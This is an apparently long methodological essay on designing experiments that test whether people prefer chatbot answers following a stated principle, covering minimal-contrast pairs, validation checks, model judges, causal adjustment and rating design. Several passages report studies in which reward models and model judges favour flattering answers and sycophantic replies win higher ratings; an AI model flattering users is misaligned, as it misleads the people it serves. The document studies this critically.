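When two answers had different scores and a participant didn't rank them equally, the participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also averaged the participants' rankings into one order for each prompt. Scores based on the full criteria matched this order for 75% of pairs, and scores based on CoVal-core matched it for 76%. These percentages are higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. Chance would be 50% on both measures.

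The results are good evidence that the criteria capture something people care about, but weaker evidence that people preferred the rewrites because of the added criteria. Both figures combine all three pairs, including those in which one answer is the unedited original. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how often the rewrite with added criteria beat the rubric-blind one, the comparison that would separate the effect of the criteria from that of general editing.

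Even that comparison would leave some differences. The two rewrites start from the same text and go through the same number of rounds, so habits like smoothing the prose should affect both about equally. But a round that adds statistics changes an answer more than a round that tidies its sentences. The post doesn't give the three answers' lengths. It does warn that training a model to maximize the score could reward verbosity, and that meeting every criterion in the full version could require an overly long answer. The rewrites with added criteria may well have been longer, and length could explain part of their success.

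When up to three criteria are added at once, a designer also can't tell which one made the difference. If the answer about basic income gains trial data, a counterargument and some history, people might prefer it for any of the three, just as they might prefer an answer that follows a merged principle for any of its parts. That was fine for Hitzig and colleagues, who wanted to test the scores as a whole. To test one criterion, a designer would add only that one and compare the result with an answer that had a single round of general editing.

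If the control is rewritten for "general helpfulness and clarity", beating it is stronger evidence than beating an untouched answer. But a model instructed to be helpful may add trial data unasked, and then both rewrites meet the criterion. To test a single principle, the researcher should instruct the model to leave the target attribute unchanged in the control. For the vitamin D question, the researcher could request clearer prose and one more sentence of background, and forbid any remark about certainty.

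To illustrate what each comparison would measure, suppose the plain original is clumsily written, and raters value the flag at 1 point, the rewriter's polish at 2 and the extra sentence about the immune system at 0.5.

| The flagged rewrite is compared with | What the gap contains | Gap | Share choosing the flagged rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | Flag, polish and extra sentence | 3.5 | 97% |
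| A rewrite of the flagged rewrite, with the flag removed | Flag and extra sentence | 1.5 | 82% |
| A control rewrite with polish and an equally useful extra sentence | Flag | 1 | 73% |

The last row is correct only because the two extra sentences are equally useful. If the control's sentence were worth 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the gap would be zero and raters would appear not to care about the flag. Here the designer can more simply copy the flagged rewrite and delete the flag by hand, which leaves the same background sentence in both answers.

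That isn't possible for respect. The designer could instead start with a condescending answer and have the model rewrite it twice, once to make it respectful and once to make it clearer while keeping the condescension. Both versions then have the model's polish. The designer can also show raters the original next to the clearer version as a control pair, since both are condescending. If raters split evenly between them, the polish probably matters little, and the designer can use the original in the main comparison.

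## Checking the pairs and adjusting for differences that remain

Before raters see the pairs, the designer has to confirm that the two responses in each pair differ as specified and in no other way that matters. The table lists four checks with example thresholds. The designer should set the thresholds, and decide how to treat pairs that fail, before seeing any results. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to loosen a limit for a pair that took a long time to write.

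| Check | Who or what judges | Example threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target attribute changed | Five people who don't know the hypothesis | At least four pick the compliant answer | Rewrite the target sentence and repeat all the checks |
| Other attributes stayed the same | A program for length and layout; people or a model for facts, tone and helpfulness | Same claims, lengths within 10%, tone within half a point on a five-point scale | Remove the difference and repeat all the checks |
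| Both answers are plausible | People who see only one answer each | Both seem natural about as often as real chatbot answers do | Edit the shared text, or drop the prompt |
| Unrelated principles don't favor either answer | A model | Across 100 pairs, it picks the compliant answer 40–60% of the time | Look for a difference that runs through the whole set |

### Checking the target attribute

For the vitamin D pair, the checkers are asked "Which answer says that the evidence is uncertain?", with "both" and "neither" as options. Including these options reduces the effect of guessing. If five people guessed at random, the compliant answer would get at least four votes 19% of the time with two options, but less than 2% of the time with four. Like the people who confirmed the specification, the checkers shouldn't rate the pairs later.

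A model could do this more cheaply, but it may miss small changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, with a minimum agreement of 0.75 set in advance. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when they should have, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit called for it. They more often missed edits that made a claim stronger, for instance by removing a hedge, than edits that extended it to more situations.

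The vitamin D pair differs by one hedge, so a model alone would check it poorly. The judges in this test scored one claim at a time, though, and might do better if they saw both answers. Chen and colleagues also used separate model families to write the edits, verify them and judge them, so that no model checked its own work. Designers can easily do the same.

### Checking everything else

If both answers come from a template, a program can confirm that they are identical outside the target sentence. Otherwise someone has to compare facts, tone and helpfulness, and a checker who likes the flag may also rate the flagged answer as friendlier. Models show this halo effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 models score essays and found that their scores for different traits still correlated at 0.26 on average after accounting for the essays' real quality. That figure depends heavily on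 how the scores are calibrated, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also cites evidence that models conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. It is safer to ask about each attribute in a separate prompt. If the target is a single sentence, the designer can also delete it before asking about tone.

The limits can conflict. The answers in the vitamin D pair are 60 and 50 words long, so the pair fails a 10% limit on length difference. Deleting the hand-washing tip from the flagged answer would fix that, but the answers would no longer make the same claims. Designers should state in the specification, in advance, which exception is allowed.

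Some differences are too small to disqualify any one pair but run in the same direction in every pair. If every compliant answer is three words longer, all the pairs may pass, yet length alone identifies the compliant answer every time. Chen and colleagues looked for such patterns in five public sets of labelled answers. Simple predictors that used only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. One set, RewardBench, controls length by keeping correct answers no longer than incorrect ones. This reversed the length bias instead of removing it, and the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A designer can run the same kind of predictor on the finished set to check whether it finds the compliant answer much more than half the time.

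### Checking plausibility

Each plausibility checker should see only one answer from a pair, because people who see both will spot the edit. The designer mixes in unedited chatbot answers for comparison. If checkers call 85% of those natural, they should call close to 85% of the paired answers natural too. As with BLiMP's odd sentences, it matters more that the two answers in a pair score alike than that both score high.

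### Checking with unrelated principles

The designer can also ask a model which vitamin D answer is less racist. Neither is racist, so over many pairs the model should pick the compliant answer about half the time, or call a tie if the prompt allows one. If it picks the compliant answer much more often, it is probably responding to something other than the principle in the prompt.

*C3AI* includes a small test of this kind, used to validate the researchers' model judge, Llama-3-8B. They wrote 50 examples by hand to test 10 principles. Each example had a question, a response that the principle should favor and one that it should not. The model had to choose A or B, and it saw each example twice, with the intended response in a different position each time, which made 100 prompts. Pairing each example with the nine other principles made another 900.

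Llama-3-8B picked the intended response in 90.0% of the matched prompts and 77.1% of the mismatched ones. The researchers explain the high second figure by saying that most principles also applied to questions written for other principles. This is plausible, since a principle about respect, for example, applies to almost any conversation. But suppose the model picks the intended response 90% of the time when a mismatched principle applies and favors it, and 50% of the time otherwise. Mismatched principles would then have to apply and favor the intended response in about 68% of the prompts to produce 77.1%.

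Another possible explanation is that the intended responses were better overall. Someone who writes one response to follow a sensible principle and another to break it may well make the first more helpful. The model would then favor that response under any principle, and the 90.0% would partly reflect quality. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 77.1% corresponds to a gap of 1.2 and 90.0% to a gap of 2.2, so the matching principle would account for less than half of the larger gap.

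Two additions to the test would separate these explanations. One is to show the model the same pairs with no principle. The other is to have people mark which mismatched principles apply to each example, without seeing the model's choices.

| Prompt | Intended response chosen if principles applied to other questions | Intended response chosen if it was simply better |
|---|---|---|
| No principle | About 50% | About 77% |
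| Mismatched principle that doesn't apply | About 50% | About 77% |
| Mismatched principle that applies | About 90% | About 77% |

Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the results would fall in between. The *C3AI* validation reports none of these conditions, so we can't tell how much of its 77.1% each explanation accounts for.

The middle row is the most useful for checking pairs. With no principle in the prompt, a model may choose the flagged vitamin D answer because of the flag, and that is no reason to reject the pair. The designer should therefore use principles that people have confirmed don't apply. "Choose the most truthful response" would be a bad choice because an honest flag arguably makes an answer more truthful.

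### How well models judge conformity

Several of these checks could use a model that judges only whether an answer follows a principle. In *Reflect*, GPT-4.1 scored answers from 1 (completely violates the principle) to 5 (completely conforms), and the researchers counted scores of 1 and 2 as violations. Its judgments of whether an answer was a violation matched those of human participants 89% of the time for one list of principles and 81% for the other, while the participants agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time.

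These figures are less impressive than they look, because violations were usually rare. In all but one condition of the main experiments, fewer than 17% of the judge's scores indicated a violation. Two judges who each called 10% of answers violations at random would agree 82% of the time. On the five-point scale, the model's and the participants' scores differed by an average of 1.03 points for one list and 0.71 for the other, and the two answers in a minimal-contrast pair might differ by no more than that.

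In the follow-up study, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 compare two answers at a time. They told it to judge only how well each answer conformed to the principles, to ignore length, fluency and general helpfulness unless the principles required them, and to call a tie when the answers were truly similar. They also showed the comparisons to 162 human annotators. The model agreed with the majority of annotators in 73.0% to 78.9% of cases, depending on the topic. A single annotator agreed with the majority of the others in 52.2% to 73.0% of cases.

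The agreement depended heavily on how close the two answers were. One answer always came from a model trained to critique and revise its own drafts. The other came from a model with the principles in its prompt, sometimes along with instructions to critique and revise, which usually made its answers stronger.

| Principles | Model and majority, weaker rival | Model and majority, stronger rival | One person and the others, weaker rival | One person and the others, stronger rival |
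|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 96.6% | 60.7% | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 43.3% |
| Medicine | 89.5% | 55.6% | 79.7% | 65.1% |

With the stronger rival, people agreed less with one another, but the model's agreement with them fell much further. Each figure for the model is based on only 15 to 29 comparisons. The judge also had to weigh many principles at once, which should be harder than checking whether one sentence is present in a minimal-contrast pair. Still, a model judge that agrees with people on obvious cases may not agree with them on close ones, so a designer should validate it on pairs like those in the test.

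It isn't clear how well the instruction to ignore length worked. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those from the stronger rival. When Bell and colleagues kept only comparisons in which both methods had revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the rival's, the trained model's win rate fell from 55.0% to 45.2% for one model, 76.9% to 73.1% for another and 82.9% to 75.8% for a third. They describe the results as largely consistent across length limits, and the samples were small. But one would expect win rates to fall like this if length still had some influence.

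*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that more responses pass a given mark on a model's scores than on reference labels. A designer can have people label a sample of pairs, set the model's pass mark to match their decisions, and send borderline pairs to people.

### When only the easy pairs survive

A designer who discards every failed pair may test the principle mostly where it is easy to test. Suppose 60 of 100 planned pairs are about simple factual questions and 40 are about emotional or political ones. If 90% of the factual pairs pass the checks but only 25% of the others do, 54 factual pairs and 10 others remain. If raters choose the compliant answer 75% of the time on factual questions and 55% of the time on the rest, they would choose it 67% of the time across all 100 planned pairs but 72% of the time across the 64 that remain.

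The first remedy is to repair failed pairs instead of dropping them. The designer should also record the reason for every rejection and report how many pairs of each kind passed. Reweighting the remaining pairs to the planned 60:40 mix gives 67% again, but only if the ten difficult pairs that passed resemble the 30 that failed. If no difficult pairs had passed, reweighting would be impossible and the result would apply only to factual questions.

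A strict check on the target attribute can cause a similar bias, because checkers agree most readily on large differences, which also produce more lopsided votes. In Chen and colleagues' study, judges did better on claims that covered more situations than on claims stated more strongly, and this gap was larger among the edits on which all three annotators agreed. To limit this bias, the specification should set a maximum size for the difference as well as a minimum.

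Researchers sometimes exclude a whole topic. Bell and colleagues left legal principles out of their main results because they couldn't validate the judge on that topic, and reported the legal results in an appendix. The judge also gave their method its lowest win rates on legal principles, although the human annotators still preferred it.

### Adjusting for measured differences

Pairs that pass will still differ a little, and the designer can adjust for this once the ratings are in. The regression for length described earlier extends to other attributes:

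log-odds of choosing the compliant answer = β₀ + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in warmth) + …

As before, β₀ is the preference that remains when all the measured differences are zero. This assumes that the designer has accurately measured every difference that matters and that each difference has the same effect in every pair.

The differences also have to vary from pair to pair. Suppose the flag makes every compliant answer ten words longer, and 73% of raters choose the compliant answer, which is a log-odds of about 1. A β₀ of 1 with no effect of length fits these votes, and a β₀ of 0 with an effect of 0.1 per word fits them equally well. More raters wouldn't help, because both sets of values predict the same votes.

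Adjusting for length is also imprecise when the length difference varies only a little from pair to pair. If the flagged answers are ten words longer on average, with a standard deviation of one word, then equal length is far outside the data. The standard error of the estimate at equal length is about ten times as large as it would be if the length differences varied just as much but averaged zero.

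Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If people like the flag because it makes an answer sound trustworthy, adjusting for perceived trustworthiness removes part of the effect the designer wants to measure. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) describes the same kind of bias when researchers adjust for text that the treatment has changed.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

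A regression adjusts only for the differences that someone thought to measure. Researchers who study how texts affect readers have therefore tried to adjust for the text as a whole, using a language model's internal numerical representation of it.

These numbers usually also reveal whether the text has the target attribute. This is a problem because estimating the effect of a flag requires comparing flagged and unflagged answers that are otherwise alike. If the numbers used to match answers also reveal the flag, no such matches exist. This violates a condition called overlap, which requires that answers with and without the flag both be possible at any values of the features being adjusted for. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes a method meant to keep the information that affects readers' reactions and discard information that only identifies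 the attribute.

In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. If the best possible classifier can identify the attribute from the representation with only 1% error, at most 10% of texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of having it. Nearly all the rest offer no good comparison. They propose removing the words that define the attribute before the model learns its representation. Like a template, this works better for a flag than for respect. Replacing the words with a placeholder can also fail, because only the flagged answers would contain the placeholder.

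Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, take the representation from the model that generated the text. An open model such as Llama 3 writes each text, or repeats an existing one word for word, and the researchers save the model's internal numbers. They then show the texts to randomly chosen people and record a rating for each. A neural network condenses the saved numbers into a smaller summary of whatever in the text, other than the target attribute, predicts the ratings. After this step, the researchers use the summary to estimate how likely each text was to have the target attribute. They keep the steps separate because combining them would push the attribute into the summary and destroy the overlap.

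The method rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in a test of the flag |
|---|---|
| A person's rating depends only on the text shown | Earlier answers influence the rating |
| People receive texts at random | Doctors see more of the flagged answers |
| The text settles whether the attribute is present | Some raters don't read "could change" as expressing doubt |
| The other relevant features also depend only on the text, and a short summary can capture them | Too many separate details affect the ratings |
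| Separability: the attribute and the other features can vary independently | Every flagged answer is longer |
| The model always produces the same text from the same internal state | The designer samples its answers at random |

Imai and Nakamura applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 1,886 people rated biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. They estimated that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 points and an implausible +45.7 points.

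In simulations, the method worked well when separability held. When the researchers defined the target and an off-target feature by two topics that shared most of their keywords, every method they tested performed poorly. A sign of the problem was that many texts had an estimated chance of having the attribute close to zero. As a more direct check, the researchers suggest changing only the target attribute in the texts, collecting new ratings and comparing the estimates. That amounts to building minimal-contrast pairs, so the adjustment can supplement such pairs but is a poor substitute for them. The adjustment also needs a rating for each answer instead of a choice between two, and the smallest simulation used 1,000 texts, far more than the few dozen pairs in a typical test.

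Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, instead search for the feature of a text that most affects an outcome, such as which style of course description attracts the most students. Their method assumes that the recorded background facts cover every common cause of the text and the outcome. It also requires that both high and low values of the feature occur among texts that are otherwise alike. In practice, they hold fixed a simpler description of the text, such as its content, and assume that nothing else changes with the feature. If formal course descriptions are also longer, the method estimates the effect of formality and length together, a combination they call a "bundled policy".

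*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off. A fuller description of the rest of the text omits fewer features that could bias the estimate, but it also reduces the overlap between texts with and without the target feature. No description solves the problem when an off-target feature always accompanies the target. For example, if flagged answers are always longer, a description that includes length leaves no short flagged answers to compare with short plain ones, while one that omits length mixes the effect of the flag with that of the extra words. Double rewriting has the same limit.

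The designer then needs different pairs. Adding a 20-word background sentence to only the plain answer in half of the pairs would make the flagged answer ten words shorter in those pairs and leave it ten words longer in the rest. Adding a ten-word sentence to both answers in some pairs wouldn't help, because the difference in length would stay the same. The sentences added to the plain answers must be about as useful, word for word, as the flag's extra words, or their content becomes a new off-target difference.

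## Collecting and reading the ratings

Once the pairs have passed the checks, the designer decides what to ask the raters and how to show them the answers. Both choices can change the result, even though the answers stay the same.

### What to ask

The designer should ask raters which answer they prefer, without mentioning the principle. The checkers have already judged which vitamin D answer is more open about uncertainty. If the designer asks raters the same thing, almost everyone will choose the flagged answer, including people who find such flags annoying.

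Even thinking about criteria before voting may change the vote. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), human assessors compared two systems that search documents and write answers. When assessors judged the answers as a whole, one system won by 1,213 to 1,063 on a Bradley–Terry scale. When they first listed key facts from the documents, the other won by 1,125 to 1,049. The topics also differed, so the method may not fully explain the reversal.

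*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label things differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether something breaks a rule. Some people said whether a photo showed an aggressive dog, while others read a policy against aggressive dogs and said whether the photo violated it. According to MIT's article about the study, people who hadn't seen the policy gave more labels that amounted to violations. The average difference ranged from 8% for photos of clothing to 20% for the dogs. This is a good reason to ask checkers "Which answer says that the evidence is uncertain?" rather than "Which answer breaks the rule?"

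Raters may also interpret "better" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Raters' satisfaction with an answer can also differ from how accurate they think it is, as Nahar and colleagues found with false answers and refusals. A more concrete question is "Which answer would you rather get if you had asked this?"

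### Whether to allow ties

Suppose 100 people rate the vitamin D pair: 31 choose the flagged answer, 19 choose the plain one and 50 have no preference. If the designer drops the ties, the flagged answer gets 62%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, it gets 56%. The designer should report all three counts, because neither percentage shows that half of the raters had no preference.

Developers often discard "equal" votes. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, removed all of them before training a reward model on choices, because the standard training formula can't use them. That may be fine for training, but a test of a principle may find that raters are indifferent.

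Raters also disagree about when to call a tie. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares a model judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither the model nor the person called a tie, they chose the same answer 88–93% of the time, so much of their disagreement was about whether to call a tie. The designer can reduce this problem by asking people who choose "no preference" which answer they would pick if they had to, which records slight preferences while keeping the ties on record.

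Model judges often pick a winner between answers that should tie. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in a feature such as assertiveness, and told the models to judge only the formatting. The models called a tie in 2–7% of side-by-side comparisons, but gave the two answers identical scores 85–93% of the time when they saw them separately.

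### Hiding the principle and mixing the order

Raters who see six pairs in a row that differ by a sentence expressing doubt will work out what the test is about. The designer can limit each rater to a few pairs and mix in *filler pairs*, which differ in other ways. It also helps to ask raters at the end what they thought the study was testing. The annotators for *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) had to state whether anyone had told them the study's aims and whether they had seen any of its results.

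Each rater should see the two answers in a random left-right order. If people without a preference choose the left-hand answer 55% of the time, a compliant answer that is always on the left gets 55% of their votes just because of its position. The reviewers for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) saw texts in random order and didn't know which experimental condition had produced each one.

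The designer also needs to know which raters endorse the public statement, since the aim is to learn whether those raters want the behavior when they see it. Asking raters just before the vote would reveal the principle, so the question should come afterwards or in a separate survey weeks earlier. An overall result of 62% could come from 70% among the three-fifths of raters who endorse the statement and 50% among the rest.

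Finally, some raters can see the same pair twice, with the positions swapped. A rater who chooses a different response the second time probably has no firm preference between the two. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 20% of 683 cases where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

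### People's ratings of double-rewritten pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the main published case of people judging pairs like these. It covers five features that language models tend to overuse: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o produced the pairs by double rewriting, first adding a feature and then removing it.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, choosing an answer or "Tie" and writing a short reason. For four of the features, the researchers recruited participants online and limited each person to three pairs per study, so few people could have noticed a pattern. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because that feature required expertise. They knew what the study was about, so their verdicts are weaker evidence of what an unprompted reader would prefer.

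Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority vote on each pair with the choices of four reward models. The table shows how often people and reward models chose the answer with the added feature.

| Added feature | Most people chose it | Reward models chose it | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% | 80.7% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 71.9% |
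| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% | 85.7% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | 74.1% |

The researchers also asked three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge the pairs. They chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time. A designer who used the models instead of people would have concluded that the public likes flattery.

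The result for length is also surprising, because longer answers had higher ratings in PRISM. Here the rewriter was supposed to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, which mostly produces padding, and people apparently don't like extra words for their own sake.

For flattery, 15 of the 100 pairs had no majority for either answer, the most for any feature. The percentages seem to leave such pairs out, since the 20.9% for jargon matches 19 of the 91 pairs that had a winner. The figure of about 50% for flattery would then rest on 85 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 61%. That interval still excludes the model judges' figures.

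The agreement column counts a pair as 1 if all three people agreed and as two-thirds if only two did. Three people choosing between two answers at random would score 75% on average, so the 74.1% for flattery is no better than chance. People didn't share a view about which flattering answers were good. They may have been indifferent, or some may have liked flattery while others disliked it. Each person rated too few pairs for the study to distinguish these explanations.

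Majority votes also make preferences look stronger than they are. If each person has a 30% chance of choosing the answer with jargon, a majority of three people will choose it only 22% of the time. A designer should report individual votes, or at least avoid comparing a majority figure from one study with an individual figure from another.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. The models' rate of disagreement with the human majority then fell by 23 percentage points on vagueness and 17 on jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

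For flattery, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, and for lists from 12.6% to 17.3%. The researchers call this overcorrection, since the models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did and now chose them even less. The evidence is weak because the 95% interval for the change in disagreement on flattery runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 19, and no model can reliably match a majority vote that is close to random. Still, one would expect this training to cause overcorrection, because every new example marked the flattering answer as worse while people chose such answers half the time. Developers should find out what people prefer before training a model to avoid a feature.

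### When the difference is too conspicuous

In ordinary training data, when only one of two answers had jargon, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, they chose it only 20.9% of the time. The rate for answers with lists rose from 65.5% in ordinary data to about 90% in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the features more when nothing else differed.

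A serious objection to minimal-contrast pairs is that, if the statement of uncertainty stands out, raters may just ask themselves whether AI should admit doubt. Their votes would then reflect their opinion of the principle and show little about how they would react to the answer.

The jargon result has other possible explanations. In ordinary answers, jargon often comes with real expertise, and the rewritten pairs were meant to remove that advantage. The rewrites may also have used more jargon than a chatbot normally would, as in one example that turns "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis". For length, flattery and vagueness, the link between the feature and people's choices was much the same in both kinds of data.

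But older research on decisions also supports the objection. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed studies in which people judged options either side by side (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*). In one study, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other gave each side $500. Side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

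Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals by how easy an attribute is to judge on its own. People can easily see that $600 against $800 is unequal, but they struggle to judge whether $600 is a good settlement until they see $500 next to it. They therefore give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone when they see the options side by side.

The analysis by Hsee and colleagues raises a particular problem for minimal-contrast pairs. Suppose two applicants to a business school are identical except that one scored 610 on the admission test and the other 590. Hsee and colleagues argue that people who see both will always favor the applicant with 610, even if they don't know whether 20 points matter, provided they care about scores and know that higher is better. In the same way, raters who think that flagging doubt is good may all choose the flagged answer, even if they care about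 it very little. A 90% win rate would then show that raters agree on which answer is better, but hardly anything about how much better they find it.

A designer can check whether raters are just identifying the answer that has a flag by testing a weaker and a stronger flag, each against an answer without one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a bigger difference between the answers should produce a bigger majority. If both flags win by the same large margin, raters may just be noticing that a flag is there.

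The flattery result suggests that raters' choices don't always match the principles they would endorse. Most people would probably say they don't want a chatbot to flatter them, yet raters chose the flattering answers about half the time. However, GPT-4o was instructed not to be "over the top", so some raters may not have noticed the flattery.

The usual reply to the objection is separate evaluation, in which half of the raters see the flagged answer, the other half see the plain one, and everyone rates their answer on a scale. This way, nobody can compare the two versions. Showing the same person both answers at different times isn't enough because, as Hsee and colleagues note, people may remember the earlier option and compare it with the later one.

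Raters can still judge many prompts. Reading researchers use a *Latin square*, a rotation in which every item appears in every condition but each participant sees it only once. *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers* describes such a design, with made-up words as fillers. For the flagging test, a rater might see the flagged answer about vitamin D, the plain answer about another uncertain claim, and several unrelated answers. The unrelated answers are fillers, which make the pattern across prompts harder to spot. Filler pairs also help in a side-by-side test, but raters can still see the extra sentence when they compare the two answers in a pair.

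People may rate replies quite differently when they see them separately instead of side by side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people read a single AI reply about a personal conflict or discuss a conflict with a single AI model. People rated sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of the user's actions. These replies gave opposite verdicts on the user's behavior, so they weren't minimal-contrast pairs, and the study doesn't show whether people would like flattery less if they saw a plain answer next to it. Testing that would require showing the same minimal-contrast pairs both separately and side by side.

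Participants in that study often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Raters' written reasons may also be misleading, since people may like an answer for its flattery and sincerely give another reason.

Separate ratings have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a difference that people would care about if they noticed it. A reader will recognize an insult without a polite answer for comparison, but may never notice that a flag is missing. When Tripathi and colleagues added an irrelevant feature to the answer a model judge had originally ranked lower, the judge's preference changed in 35% of side-by-side comparisons but only 9% of separate ratings. The lower rate is an advantage only because the feature was irrelevant, and would have been a fault if the feature had been the target attribute. In *MENLO* (2025), model judges scored answers much more reliably when they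 saw both at once.

The two methods often disagree when people are the raters. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers and found that the judgments conflicted in 58% of comparisons, where either method could produce a tie. The conflicts mostly involved answers that people considered close in quality, as the answers in a minimal-contrast pair usually are.

Separate ratings also require more people. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the flag raises the average by 0.2, the designer needs about 880 ratings of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result, even if all the ratings are independent.

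*On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* concludes that neither side-by-side nor single-answer evaluation is reliable and that the choice depends on the goal. Side-by-side pairs are suitable for learning whether people want a behavior once they have noticed it. People should see only one answer if the goal is to learn whether the behavior changes how much they like an ordinary answer. A designer who can run both tests should use the same answers in each and report the results separately.

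### How many prompts and raters

Suppose 40 prompts each get 25 raters, every rater judges one pair, and 62% of the 1,000 votes go to the compliant answer. If the votes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 59% to 65%.

They aren't independent, because votes on the same prompt tend to be alike. People may welcome a flag on a health question and find it silly on a question about cooking. Let m be the number of raters per prompt and ρ the correlation between two votes on the same prompt. The effective number of votes is then

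effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 1,000 / 3.4, or about 294. The standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 / 294, which is 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 68%. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the true share of votes for the compliant answer varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

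Adding prompts helps much more than adding raters:

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Total votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 588 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 |

With 40 prompts, the effective number of votes can never exceed 400, however many people take part.

If each person rates several pairs, their votes are correlated too. A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that accounts for differences between raters and between prompts. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains that the items in an experiment are a sample of all the items researchers could have used, and that the analysis has to treat them as a sample if its conclusions are to apply to other items. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations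 per condition, such as 40 participants and 40 items, for reaction-time experiments. That number doesn't apply to votes on chatbot answers, so the designer can instead run a small pilot to estimate the correlations and then simulate the full study.

### What a win, a tie and a loss mean

If the compliant answer gets 62%, with an interval of 56% to 68%, raters preferred the behavior on prompts like these, at the strength tested. The size of the preference is still uncertain, because the interval covers reward gaps from about 0.25 to 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale. A win also doesn't mean that people want the behavior everywhere. If the compliant answer wins on 30 prompts and loses on ten, the designer should look at what the ten have in common.

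A tie, or a result near 50%, can have several causes. Raters may not care about the behavior, or two groups of them may want opposite things. If half of the raters choose the flagged answer 73% of the time and the other half choose it 27% of the time, the overall rate is 50%. Having each person rate several pairs would reveal such a split, because each person would tend to choose the same kind of answer.

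The difference may also be too small to notice. Suppose only 20% of raters notice the flag, 80% of those choose the flagged answer, and everyone else splits evenly. The flagged answer then gets 56% of the votes. With 294 effective votes, the interval would run from about 50% to 62%, so the designer could easily miss a preference shared by 80% of the raters who noticed the flag.

After the vote, the designer can hide the answers and ask the raters whether either answer said that the evidence was uncertain. The earlier checks don't show whether raters noticed this statement, because the checkers knew what to look for. The designer shouldn't simply discard the raters who missed it, since people who care about uncertainty may be more likely to notice it. It is better to repeat the test with a clearer statement.

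To conclude that people hardly care, the designer needs a precise result near 50%. Suppose the designer decides in advance that anything between 45% and 55% is too small to matter. Even if the vote came out at exactly 50%, it would take about 384 effective votes for the whole 95% interval to fit within that range. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, that requires about 220 raters for each of 40 prompts, or nine for each of 80.

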